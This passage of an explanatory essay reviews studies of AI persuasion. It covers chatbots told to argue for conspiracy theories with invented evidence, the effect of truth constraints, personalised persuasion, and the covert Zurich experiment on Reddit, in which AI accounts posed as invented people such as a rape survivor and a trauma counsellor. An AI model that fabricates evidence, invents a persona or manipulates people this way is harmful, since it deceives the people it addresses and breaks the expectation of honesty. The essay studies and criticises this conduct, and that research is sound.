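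Participants also thought well of the AI that misled them. In Study 1 they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them new things, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI, and rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8. They found it more collaborative and about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Some of this may have little to do with the quality of the arguments, because someone who half believes a theory has probably already heard the official account, and a debunking AI has to contradict them. The paper also reports a pooled analysis of all four studies in which the debunking AI got the better ratings. This seems to conflict with the paper's own summary, so the ratings are probably the least reliable part of the result.

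### Where truth did better

In Study 1, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while bunking shifted only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. Bunking mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, and debunking led a smaller number to abandon it. This makes sense if one solid fact can rule out a theory but one invented document can't prove it. The scale may also have contributed. The average starting point was 55, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40.

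For ethical reasons, participants whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving the study. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the full earlier transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In Study 1, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In Study 2, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level.

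One participant in Study 2 began at 49% confidence that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control behaviour, reached 99% after the chatbot supplied fabricated evidence, and finished at 10% after the correction. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and few participants are likely to have changed their views this much.

The correction more than undid the harm, but people who heard the false case first still ended up believing the theory more than those who never heard it. Debunking from the start took people about 12 points below their starting belief in Study 1 and 13 in Study 2, and those who heard the false case first ended up roughly 6 and 10 points higher than that. The gap may exist because the correction aimed to rebut particular claims, while debunking from the start aimed to refute the whole theory. The correction also took place under ideal conditions. It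 came within minutes, with a confession and a complete record of what the first AI had claimed, none of which is available to someone misled by a chatbot at home.

Study 4 tested whether the effects extended to what people say in public. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the proportion who would post against it by 22.2 points. Bunking had much less effect, even with models that followed the instruction to argue for the theory. The largest increase in posting in favour was 8.8 points, with Claude Opus 4.6, which could plausibly be due to chance.

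The same bunking conversations had changed private belief a great deal, so people seem to apply a stricter standard to what they publish. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that may be false. Fear of looking foolish would produce the same result. The gap remained among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. The restraint could slow the spread of a false theory, but it doesn't show that anyone evaluated the theory better.

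### Telling the chatbot to stick to the truth

In Study 3, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. The table compares this "truth constraint" with the first two studies. A claim counts as false if an AI fact-checker with web access scored its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Belief after bunking | Belief after debunking | False claims, bunking | False claims, debunking |
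|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint cut the effect of bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory) by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before, which gave the true side an advantage it had lacked. Participants in the three studies were similarly unsure of their theories and were no better able to check claims when the constraint applied, so the advantage came from restricting what the chatbot could use in its arguments.

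The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing the other side. Belief then fell by 14.4 points on average. If *x* is the average rise in the other 85.2% of conversations, then:

0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.55

This makes *x* about 7.8 points. Roughly 4 points of the 7.3-point drop from the standard model's 11.9 therefore came from weaker persuasion when the model complied, and a little over 3 came from its failure to comply. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to non-compliance, but on these figures non-compliance accounts for somewhat less than half of it. The split is approximate, since the model probably failed to comply most often on theories supported by the least true evidence.

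Costello and colleagues suggest that paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, explains how mostly accurate claims produced a rise of nearly eight points. A chatbot can mislead without lying by mentioning only that jet fuel can't melt steel, just as Daphne misled Charles about the shop by choosing which facts to tell him. To support this explanation, Costello and colleagues looked at the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations in each study. In the first two studies, these raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than average.

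That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody randomly assigned how accurate a conversation would be. Some theories have more real evidence in their favour than others, and a model arguing for one of those can be both accurate and persuasive. The constrained model still made some false claims, and people may have been impressed simply because a well-informed source took the theory seriously. Selective use of true claims probably explains a large part of the effect, but a proper test would give some participants the missing context for each true claim and measure how much of the effect remained.

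Study 4 showed that developers can build something like the constraint into a model. It gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theory in 88% to 97% of the conversations where they were told to, and raised belief by 23.2, 16.1 and 20.9 points respectively. GPT-5.2 complied only 21% of the time. It more often argued against the theory and sometimes declined outright, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead.

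Among the other models, making more false claims did not obviously increase persuasion. Gemini's bunking claims were false 89% of the time and Claude's 41%, yet Claude had the larger estimated effect. This fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that inaccuracy was probably a by-product of persuading with facts rather than the cause of the persuasion, but the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

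### When hardly anything is known yet

A chatbot can argue accurately only if it has accurate information, which is scarce in the first days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reported two experiments run within days of such events. The first involved 472 people who held a conspiratorial view of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second involved 1,042 who held such a view of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini about their theory, read a list of 15 established facts, or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

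The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with talking about pets. It lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution about what nobody yet knew, asked people what would change their minds, and recommended credible sources.

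The effect is roughly half the size of the 2024 one, and it suggests that persuasion may not depend on facts alone. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis in which examining specific details, such as dates and numbers, worked better than encouraging scepticism in general. An appeal to caution apparently still has some effect without such details. It may also be the better argument, because a person who is 70% sure of a plot a week after a shooting, with almost no evidence, ought to be less sure whatever later turns out to be true.

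Costello, Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies, in which case one would hope the debunking failed, but they didn't test whether it would. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people he had not been killed. Leaving these out made no substantive difference to the immediate results, but the error shows that an AI instructed to correct people can itself be wrong.

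The evidence for lasting benefits is mixed. People who had one of the Trump conversations were less inclined, two months later, to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church.

### What equal success does and doesn't prove

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that persuasion by facts is "truth-blind" on the receiving end, because people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation. Someone who reasoned perfectly from what they heard would also be equally easy to persuade in either direction if they couldn't tell true reports from false ones, so this doesn't show that critical evaluation has failed altogether.

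Suppose a chatbot reports a government memo of a kind that would exist 60% of the time if a theory were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The reader thinks there is a probability *h* that the chatbot reports only real documents. Otherwise, it would produce such a memo whatever the facts. By Bayes' rule, the report should multiply the reader's odds by:

(0.6*h* + 1 − *h*) / (0.2*h* + 1 − *h*)

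A reader who gives the theory a 50% chance and puts *h*, their trust in the chatbot, at 0.9 should move to about 70% after reading the memo supporting it. With *h* at 0.5 they should move to only 57%, and with *h* at zero they shouldn't move at all. An equally strong memo against the theory would take the same three readers to 30%, 43% and 50%. The size of the shift depends on how much the reader trusts the chatbot, and equal shifts in the two directions show only that readers trusted it as much when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it.

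Whether these participants skipped a check they needed therefore depends on whether their trust was reasonable. In general it probably was, because people who use mainstream chatbots mostly get accurate answers to factual questions, and the participants had no particular reason to think that researchers had told this one to lie. But the consent form warned that the information might not be accurate. Users also have some reason to doubt a chatbot that claims the moon landings were faked. That reason is weaker for people who already consider the hoax about as likely as not, and the researchers had deliberately recruited such people. The results don't show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic, who could have used the plausibility check that Mercier describes.

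Trust in AI seems to have mattered more than it should have. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade for or against a conspiracy theory, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. People can also adjust their trust if something prompts them to. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an LLM persuaded people less when they had heard that it was politically biased.

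Many participants in Study 4 must also have skimmed the models' arguments, perhaps taking the amount of text as a sign of a strong case. The models wrote an average of 2,580 words per conversation, which takes nearly eleven minutes to read at 238 words a minute, but the median conversation lasted 9.6 minutes, including the time participants spent typing.

Other results suggest that people did respond to the quality of the evidence. Debunking failed without counterevidence, and bunking was less effective when the model could use only accurate claims, even in conversations where it agreed to argue for the conspiracy theory. People may also do better on questions they can partly work out for themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had an advantage in conversation, though a smaller one when the persuader was an LLM.

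The most likely interpretation is that most participants made some effort to judge whether the claims supported the conclusion, did little or nothing to check whether those claims were true, and trusted the source more than they should have.

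## Persuasion tailored to the individual

The chatbots that argued people out of conspiracy theories started from each person's own reasons for believing. This is a form of personalisation, which means adapting a message to what the persuader knows about the recipient. Political campaigns call their version microtargeting, and it used to be expensive because people had to profile voters and write a separate message for each kind. An LLM can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost, so many researchers expected personalisation to make AI persuasion especially dangerous.

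### Two ways to fit a message to a person

Suppose the operator of Ruth's chatbot knows that she worries about the shops and that she scored high on a personality test for openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty. The chatbot could respond to her worry by looking for evidence about shops' takings, or appeal to her openness by describing the closure as a bold experiment for a forward-looking town. Both messages are tailored to Ruth, but only the evidence about takings helps her judge how the closure would affect the shops.

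Critics of personalisation mostly worry about the second kind. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (January 2026) gives the usual explanation for why it might work, which is that a message matching someone's lasting traits feels more relevant and makes them relate it to themselves. A message that suits the reader may also be easier to process, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. Ruth might feel that the closure is the sort of thing she supports and not notice that she has learned nothing about the shops.

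But relevance could also make people more critical. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people examine arguments more carefully when an issue matters to them, so weak arguments should be less persuasive when a message feels relevant. Researchers could test this by tailoring both strong and weak arguments. If tailoring makes people overlook weaknesses, the weak arguments should gain the most from it. If it makes people pay closer attention, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments should widen. The main experiments on AI personalisation did not vary argument strength, so they show how much tailoring persuades people but not whether it bypasses their evaluation.

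Tailoring an argument to someone's actual doubts is more benign, but it can still mislead, as it did when Mitchell's candidate Peter chose his arguments to suit each voter. If a chatbot answers only Ruth's question about the shops, it may leave out a problem with the buses that she would have cared about if she had thought of it.

### Debating GPT-4

The best-known test of AI personalisation is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited 900 American adults, who reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each then debated a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers. There were 600 debates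 on 30 topics, with 150 debates in each of the four conditions.

The researchers randomly chose which side each participant had to argue. Each debate lasted ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far each participant had moved towards the opponent's side. When GPT-4 had the survey answers, the researchers instructed it to "astutely use this information" to write more convincing arguments.

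People who debated the personalised GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have their survey answers (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also convert this odds ratio to a probability (1.812/2.812 = 0.644), meaning that when one of the two opponents was more persuasive, it was the personalised GPT-4 64.4% of the time. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 on the five-point scale, equivalent to about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

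The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal information with humans who didn't, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4 at all. GPT-4 without the information had 21.9% higher odds than the humans, which could easily be chance. One significant result and one non-significant one don't show that personalisation made the difference. As in Chaiken's experiment, the right comparison is a direct one, here between the two versions of GPT-4:

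1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personalisation raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49%. The original article reported this difference as significant (*P* = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed that value to a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage for personalisation.

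The experiment was too small for the correction to show that personalisation failed. Judging by the width of the interval, with 150 debates per condition the researchers had slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as 49%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed about 350 per condition.

The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used the information better than people did. Human debaters who had the survey answers were, if anything, less persuasive than those who didn't, with 15.7% lower odds. The difference between GPT-4's gain and the humans' loss is borderline statistically significant, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals. The comparison is also not quite fair to the humans, who had to read the profile and work out how to use it within the time limit.

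Salvi and colleagues looked for traces of personalisation in GPT-4's writing and found no meaningful difference in style. They hypothesise that GPT-4 instead raised different issues with different people. If they are right, GPT-4 chose arguments to suit the listener, as Peter did, but there is no sign that it imitated the listener's manner.

GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote more, so it did not win by volume. Knowing which arguments will suit the reader helps an AI more when it has room for only two than when it has room for twenty and can include them all. Personalisation may therefore have mattered more in these debates than it would in the long, claim-heavy conversations that later experiments used.

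The debates also differed from ordinary chatbot use because participants had to argue for a given side. In every condition except the one with the personalised GPT-4, they tended to move towards that side and away from their opponent's, which Salvi and colleagues call a backfire reaction. Perhaps participants talked themselves into the position by spending ten minutes writing arguments for it. If so, the experiment partly measures how well each opponent prevented this, whereas ordinary chatbot users would have less reason to talk themselves into a position.

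### Testing the tailoring by itself

Other early studies compared tailored and untailored messages more directly, but they reached different conclusions. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total. In these studies, messages that ChatGPT wrote to match a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unpersonalised ones.

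*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested personality matching with real political advertisements. The researchers took ten advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people high in openness. Groups of 440 and 804 people then rated how persuasive the advertisements were and answered a personality questionnaire. The mismatch between a reader and an advertisement was:

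|*z*(reader's openness) − *z*(advertisement's openness)|

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. For a reader with a *z* of +1, the mismatch is 0 with an advertisement that also scores +1, and 2 with one that scores −1. People rated the advertisements that matched them as more persuasive. However, a reader can rate an advertisement as persuasive because it appeals to them, without changing their mind.

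Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured the effect of microtargeting on political persuasion by giving GPT-4 people's self-reported demographic and political details and having it write messages on political issues. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the debate paper, summarizes the results by saying that the messages were broadly persuasive, but targeting them made no significant difference.

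These studies used models that are now several generations old. The largest test used somewhat newer ones. It was part of the 77,000-person experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots information about the participant, using three methods. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the chatbot's instructions. The second fine-tuned models on conversations that included such information. The third gave the information to a reward model, which chose the most persuasive of several candidate replies. The second and third methods also used nine more details, including age, ideology, political knowledge and trust in AI.

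On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so personalisation made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. Eleven separate estimates for different models and methods ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points. When these are weighted by precision, the average gain is roughly 0.7 points where a reward model used information about the person to choose replies and 0.4 points otherwise, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

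A gain of 0.43 points and the 49% increase in odds from the debates could both be right, because the debate estimate is very imprecise. In the debates, an 81.2% increase in odds went with a difference of about 9 points out of 100. If the same conversion holds for the effect of personalisation alone, the corrected interval runs from about −0.4 to +12 points, which includes 0.43 near the bottom. The large experiment gives a much better indication of the probable size of the effect, at least for the kinds of data and conversation it tested.

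### Why knowing more about people adds so little

Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different messages and if the persuader can predict who will respond to what. Suppose a campaign has two messages that work equally well on average. The difference between their effects varies from person to person along a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the campaign's data predict that difference with a correlation of *ρ*. If the campaign sends each person the message that should suit them better, its expected gain over sending everyone the same message is about:

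0.4*ρσ*

Suppose, hypothetically, that *σ* is 5 points and *ρ* is 0.2. The gain is then 0.4 points, about what the large experiment found. Raising *ρ* to 0.8 would increase the gain to 1.6 points. Better data therefore help, but even excellent data help little if people mostly respond to the same arguments. Political scientists disagree about how much people's responses vary, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge.

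The tests also differed in what the persuader knew and what the researchers compared it with:

| Test | Information about the person | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality-matched messages | Psychological profile | Messages without personalisation | More influential |
| Facebook advertisements | Openness to experience | Advertisements that matched less well | Rated more persuasive |
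| Political messages by GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | Untargeted messages | No significant difference |
| GPT-4 debates | Six demographic and political details | GPT-4 without the details | 49% higher odds, not significant |
| 77,000-person experiment | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine further details | Conversations without the information | +0.43 points |

Demographic details are a rough guide to what someone thinks. Two women of Ruth's age and education might hold opposite views about cars. Her own explanation of why she is undecided ought to be more useful, because the chatbot can address the reasons she gives. A personality profile could help the chatbot choose a tone she would like.

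Comparing well-matched advertisements with poorly matched ones may exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. If a well-matched advertisement does a little better than a neutral one and a poorly matched advertisement does a little worse, the gap between the matched and mismatched versions is larger than the benefit of matching. A campaign with no data would send a neutral message, so a neutral message is the relevant baseline.

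In a conversation, the comparison group also gets some personalisation. When Ruth asked about parking, the chatbot could answer her without a file on her. Participants in the large experiment likewise had plenty of chances to say what bothered them, so the chatbots that received their reasons in advance had information that the others could often get from the first reply. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having that information from the start. Adapting to a person during the conversation may be worth more, and could partly explain why conversations were more persuasive than static messages in the same experiment.

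Hackenburg and Margetts tested static political messages and found that targeted ones did not do significantly better than untargeted ones. Because neither kind could adapt to the reader's replies, adaptation during conversation can't fully explain why personalisation adds so little. Most likely, GPT-4 could infer little from demographic and political details about which arguments would work.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* doesn't resolve the question either. It found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, based on 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. When the researchers considered the model, the subject and the format together, LLMs did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But this analysis estimated five such differences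 from 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. The researchers warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, the GPT-4 debate experiment, used personalisation, so the meta-analysis provides no independent evidence about tailoring. Its literature search ended in May 2025, too early to include the 77,000-person experiment or the contests with champion debaters.

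### When tailoring makes a message worse

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, July 2026) tested a more public-spirited use of personalisation. Counterspeech means replying to hateful or abusive posts to challenge them or calm the discussion. The researchers had a small Llama 2 model write replies to toxic messages from political communities on Reddit. The ordinary version received only the toxic message. Others also received up to two earlier messages in the thread, ten of the user's past posts, or a summary of the user's style and interests based on twenty posts. The researchers built 36 versions, some with additional training.

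Crowd workers rated some of the simpler versions, which combined the thread with the user's history, as more suitable and more persuasive than the ordinary replies. Several other ways of adding context made the replies worse, perhaps because a weak model can lose track of the point it has to answer. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a current model might handle the extra context better.

The people who rated these replies were also not the ones being addressed. An onlooker may admire a reply that refers to someone's past posts, even if that person finds it intrusive. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which LLM-written replies adapted to the hateful post increased toxicity, whereas generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. That experiment is better evidence of what happens on a real platform because it measured how the targets behaved.

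### What a long memory might add

The AI persuaders in these experiments had fairly little personal information. In the debates, GPT-4 knew six facts about each participant, and each person took part only once. The chatbots in the 77,000-person experiment had at most a participant's opinion, a written explanation and nine survey answers. Salvi and colleagues expect that personality traits or moral values would produce stronger effects, and a persuader could infer some of these from people's online activity, as bots did in a covert experiment on Reddit. The small gains in the larger experiment are a reason to doubt this, but its survey answers did not include a personality profile.

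An assistant that remembers months of conversations might have a record of which arguments Ruth accepted, which ones annoyed her and what she worries about. This could raise *ρ* in the formula well above what any survey allows. Ruth might also trust the assistant more because it had been right about her tax return and her boiler, which would increase its influence even if it never tailored an argument. Neither the debates nor the 77,000-person experiment tested these effects. Testing them would require, at a minimum, studies that follow people over repeated conversations, which the meta-analysis calls for.

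A good test would randomly assign people to use an assistant with its memory on or off for several months, and then have the assistant argue for a policy. A third group could use an assistant that remembered them but couldn't access those memories when choosing its arguments, which would separate the effect of tailoring from that of familiarity. The researchers would also need to vary the quality of the arguments. If memory mainly helped the assistant answer people's real objections, it should make good arguments more persuasive by a larger margin than bad ones. If it instead made a bad argument nearly as persuasive as a good one, that would be much stronger evidence that tailoring bypasses critical evaluation than any existing study provides.

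## The covert experiment on Reddit and the use of invented authority

Ruth would at least know that an assistant with a long memory was a machine. Suppose she posted her opinion on an online forum, and a stranger replied that he had run a bakery on a street like hers and lost a third of his customers once the cars were gone. She would probably give his story some weight, though she couldn't tell whether the baker existed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies like this to real people.

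The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion that they accept may be flawed, and others try to argue them out of it. Posters who reconsider award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The forum's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI text, and the researchers didn't tell the members or the moderators what they were doing.

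### How the experiment worked

The researchers have never publicly given their names. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that software skipped any post that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had made from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

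The AI wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the chosen reply, and the team posted it from one of its accounts after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, so other members could no longer see their posts. The team continued the experiment with the other 13 accounts.

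*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a prompt that the researchers planned to use. It told the AI not to deceive people or lie about "facts and real events", but allowed it to "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. These instructions conflict, because commenters on a forum like this often use their own past as evidence. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that revealed the experiment, lists some of the resulting personas. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

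### Results without peer review

The draft reports how often each kind of comment won a delta. Nobody peer reviewed these figures, and the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

| Comments | Share winning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

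Personalisation again added very little. If the three groups were about the same size, its advantage over the generic condition was 1.2 points, with an interval from roughly −7 to +10. Imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive.

The AI's lead over human commenters looks enormous, but there are reasons to doubt its size. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and then discarded every post that its author or someone else later deleted, which left 478. People may be less likely to award a delta on a post they end up deleting. In the worst case, none of the discarded posts would have produced one. The AI won about 70 deltas on the 478 posts, again assuming equal groups, so its overall rate would then be:

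70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

This is still more than twice the human rate, so the deletions probably don't explain the whole lead.

The human baseline is also easy to beat, because it covers all direct replies to posts, including careless ones, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. The draft partly deals with this by comparing the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised AI did better than about 99% of them. But Willison points out that the AI was free to invent a life story, so its result may partly reflect an advantage over people who mostly stick to real experiences. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the comparison assumes the human commenters weren't using AI themselves.

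A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. In an example from the draft, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta to a commenter for raising factors they had ignored. That may be a small change of mind, and the researchers did not check whether any change lasted.

### What the comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, written by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions. The median comment was 226 words long. Jaidka and Ahmed used a version of Llama to label each comment for the identities it claimed or mentioned, the kinds of authority it relied on, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the person it answered. A comment could have several labels.

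| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or study | 74.8% |
| Conceded or agreed with something | 72.6% |
| Claimed personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |

The shares of comments that agreed and disagreed with the other person add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of the comments must have done both. Jaidka and Ahmed call this "calibrated contestation". For example, a reply might agree with Ruth about the cafés and then argue that she is wrong about everyone else.

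Although news reports highlighted the false trauma counsellor, the AI rarely claimed formal training or expertise. It relied far more on claims about what the supposed writer had seen or lived through. These are harder to check than a qualification because no register records personal experience.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI reversed the usual pattern on the forum. Earlier studies found that most human comments there made no claim to authority, and that the ones that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. But those findings come from other discussions, and a 226-word comment has more room for a citation and an anecdote than a short one. The high rate of disagreement is even less surprising, because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the post.

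The authority labels were also checked less than some of the others. Two people reviewed 400 of the model's labels for cognitive biases, and the researchers looked at 100 cases of claimed or mentioned identity. For authority, they relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on similar material. The labels record only that a comment cited something, so we can't tell from them how many of the cited laws and studies were real or supported the AI's claims.

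### How a false identity misleads a careful reader

Knowing who is speaking normally helps people decide how much to believe and what to check. In an experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but attributed them to different sources. For example, some students read that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with about 7% when it was distrusted. Students learned roughly as many facts from either kind of source, so credibility mainly affected whether they accepted what they had read.

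The difference had disappeared a month later. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the content but no longer readily connected it with its source. If so, readers who learn months later that a commenter was a bot may not think to revise an opinion they got from it.

In a 1993 meta-analysis, Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell estimated that differences between sources explained about 9% of the variation in persuasion on average, and differences in expertise about 16%. These averages are probably too high because they come from studies that found significant effects. In the examination experiment described earlier, the source mattered most to students whom the proposal would not affect. People who write out their opinion and ask for objections are presumably more involved than those students, so the source may matter less to them.

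On a forum, however, a claimed identity is both a credential and evidence. The stranger's claim to have a bakery gives Ruth reason to think he knows something about shops, and it is also evidence of what happens when a street closes. She could examine his argument closely and still be misled, because the false part is a claim about himself that she can't check.

The earlier calculation about a chatbot's report of a government memo also applies here. Suppose an honest former baker would report a loss 60% of the time if closures generally hurt shops and 30% of the time if they don't. A bot arguing against Ruth's opinion would report a loss in both cases. If Ruth is certain that the baker is honest, her odds that closures hurt shops should double. If she thinks there is an even chance that he is a bot, her odds should rise by only about 23%.

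A high level of trust would have been reasonable during the experiment. The researchers told members that their accounts made 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts, or about 0.2%. The share among personal stories was presumably higher, and people also lie on anonymous forums, but Ruth would have had little reason to suspect that this baker was a machine. She checked the source in the only way open to most readers, by considering what he said about himself. It is therefore more accurate to say that the researchers deceived people like her than that those people failed to evaluate what they read.

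Human liars can also invent a bakery, but the AI could invent a witness to suit any post. If Ruth had opposed the closure, it could have invented a baker whose takings went up. An invented witness is therefore as weak a piece of evidence as ten favourable findings from someone who could have found ten for either side.

According to the draft, members never raised concerns that these accounts were using AI. The shadow-bans suggest that Reddit was better at spotting them, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. A platform can look for suspicious patterns in account behavior that an individual reader usually can't see.

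### Did the authority do the persuading?

The experiment doesn't show that invented authority caused the comments to win deltas, though the comments had a lot of both. The researchers did not randomly assign some comments to include a false identity and others to leave it out. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text, so they did not test whether comments with personal stories won more deltas than those without. The archive also doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to.

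Even a comparison of deltas would be hard to interpret, because the AI might have told more personal stories about topics such as parenting, where people may be easier to persuade anyway. A better test would give different readers the same argument with an invented experience, with the same experience attributed to somebody else, or with no experience. A fourth group could read the invented version along with a warning that the writer might not be real. If the warning made the story less persuasive, the difference would show how much of the story's effect depended on the false identity.

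Other experiments suggest that an AI can persuade people without an invented identity. In the 77,000-person experiment, chatbots persuaded people without pretending to be human, and instructing the chatbots to tell stories worked no better than simply instructing them to persuade. Boissin and colleagues found that debunking worked whether or not people thought they were talking to a person. The Reddit comments may have won deltas mainly because they were clear, fairly long and full of reasons. But these experiments don't rule out an additional effect of invented experience, because a chatbot's story about somebody else differs from an apparent person's account of their own life.

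The forum also made persuasion easier. People went there to hear opposing views, and custom encouraged them to reward good objections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 participants, reports a very different result. Some participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

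The Zurich researchers hid from Reddit users that the commenter was an AI, but the users knew it was trying to change their minds. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them. Secrecy alone doesn't make AI persuasive. The Reddit results apply mainly to people who have already asked for an argument, and much less to people who are scrolling past one.

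### The defence and the objections

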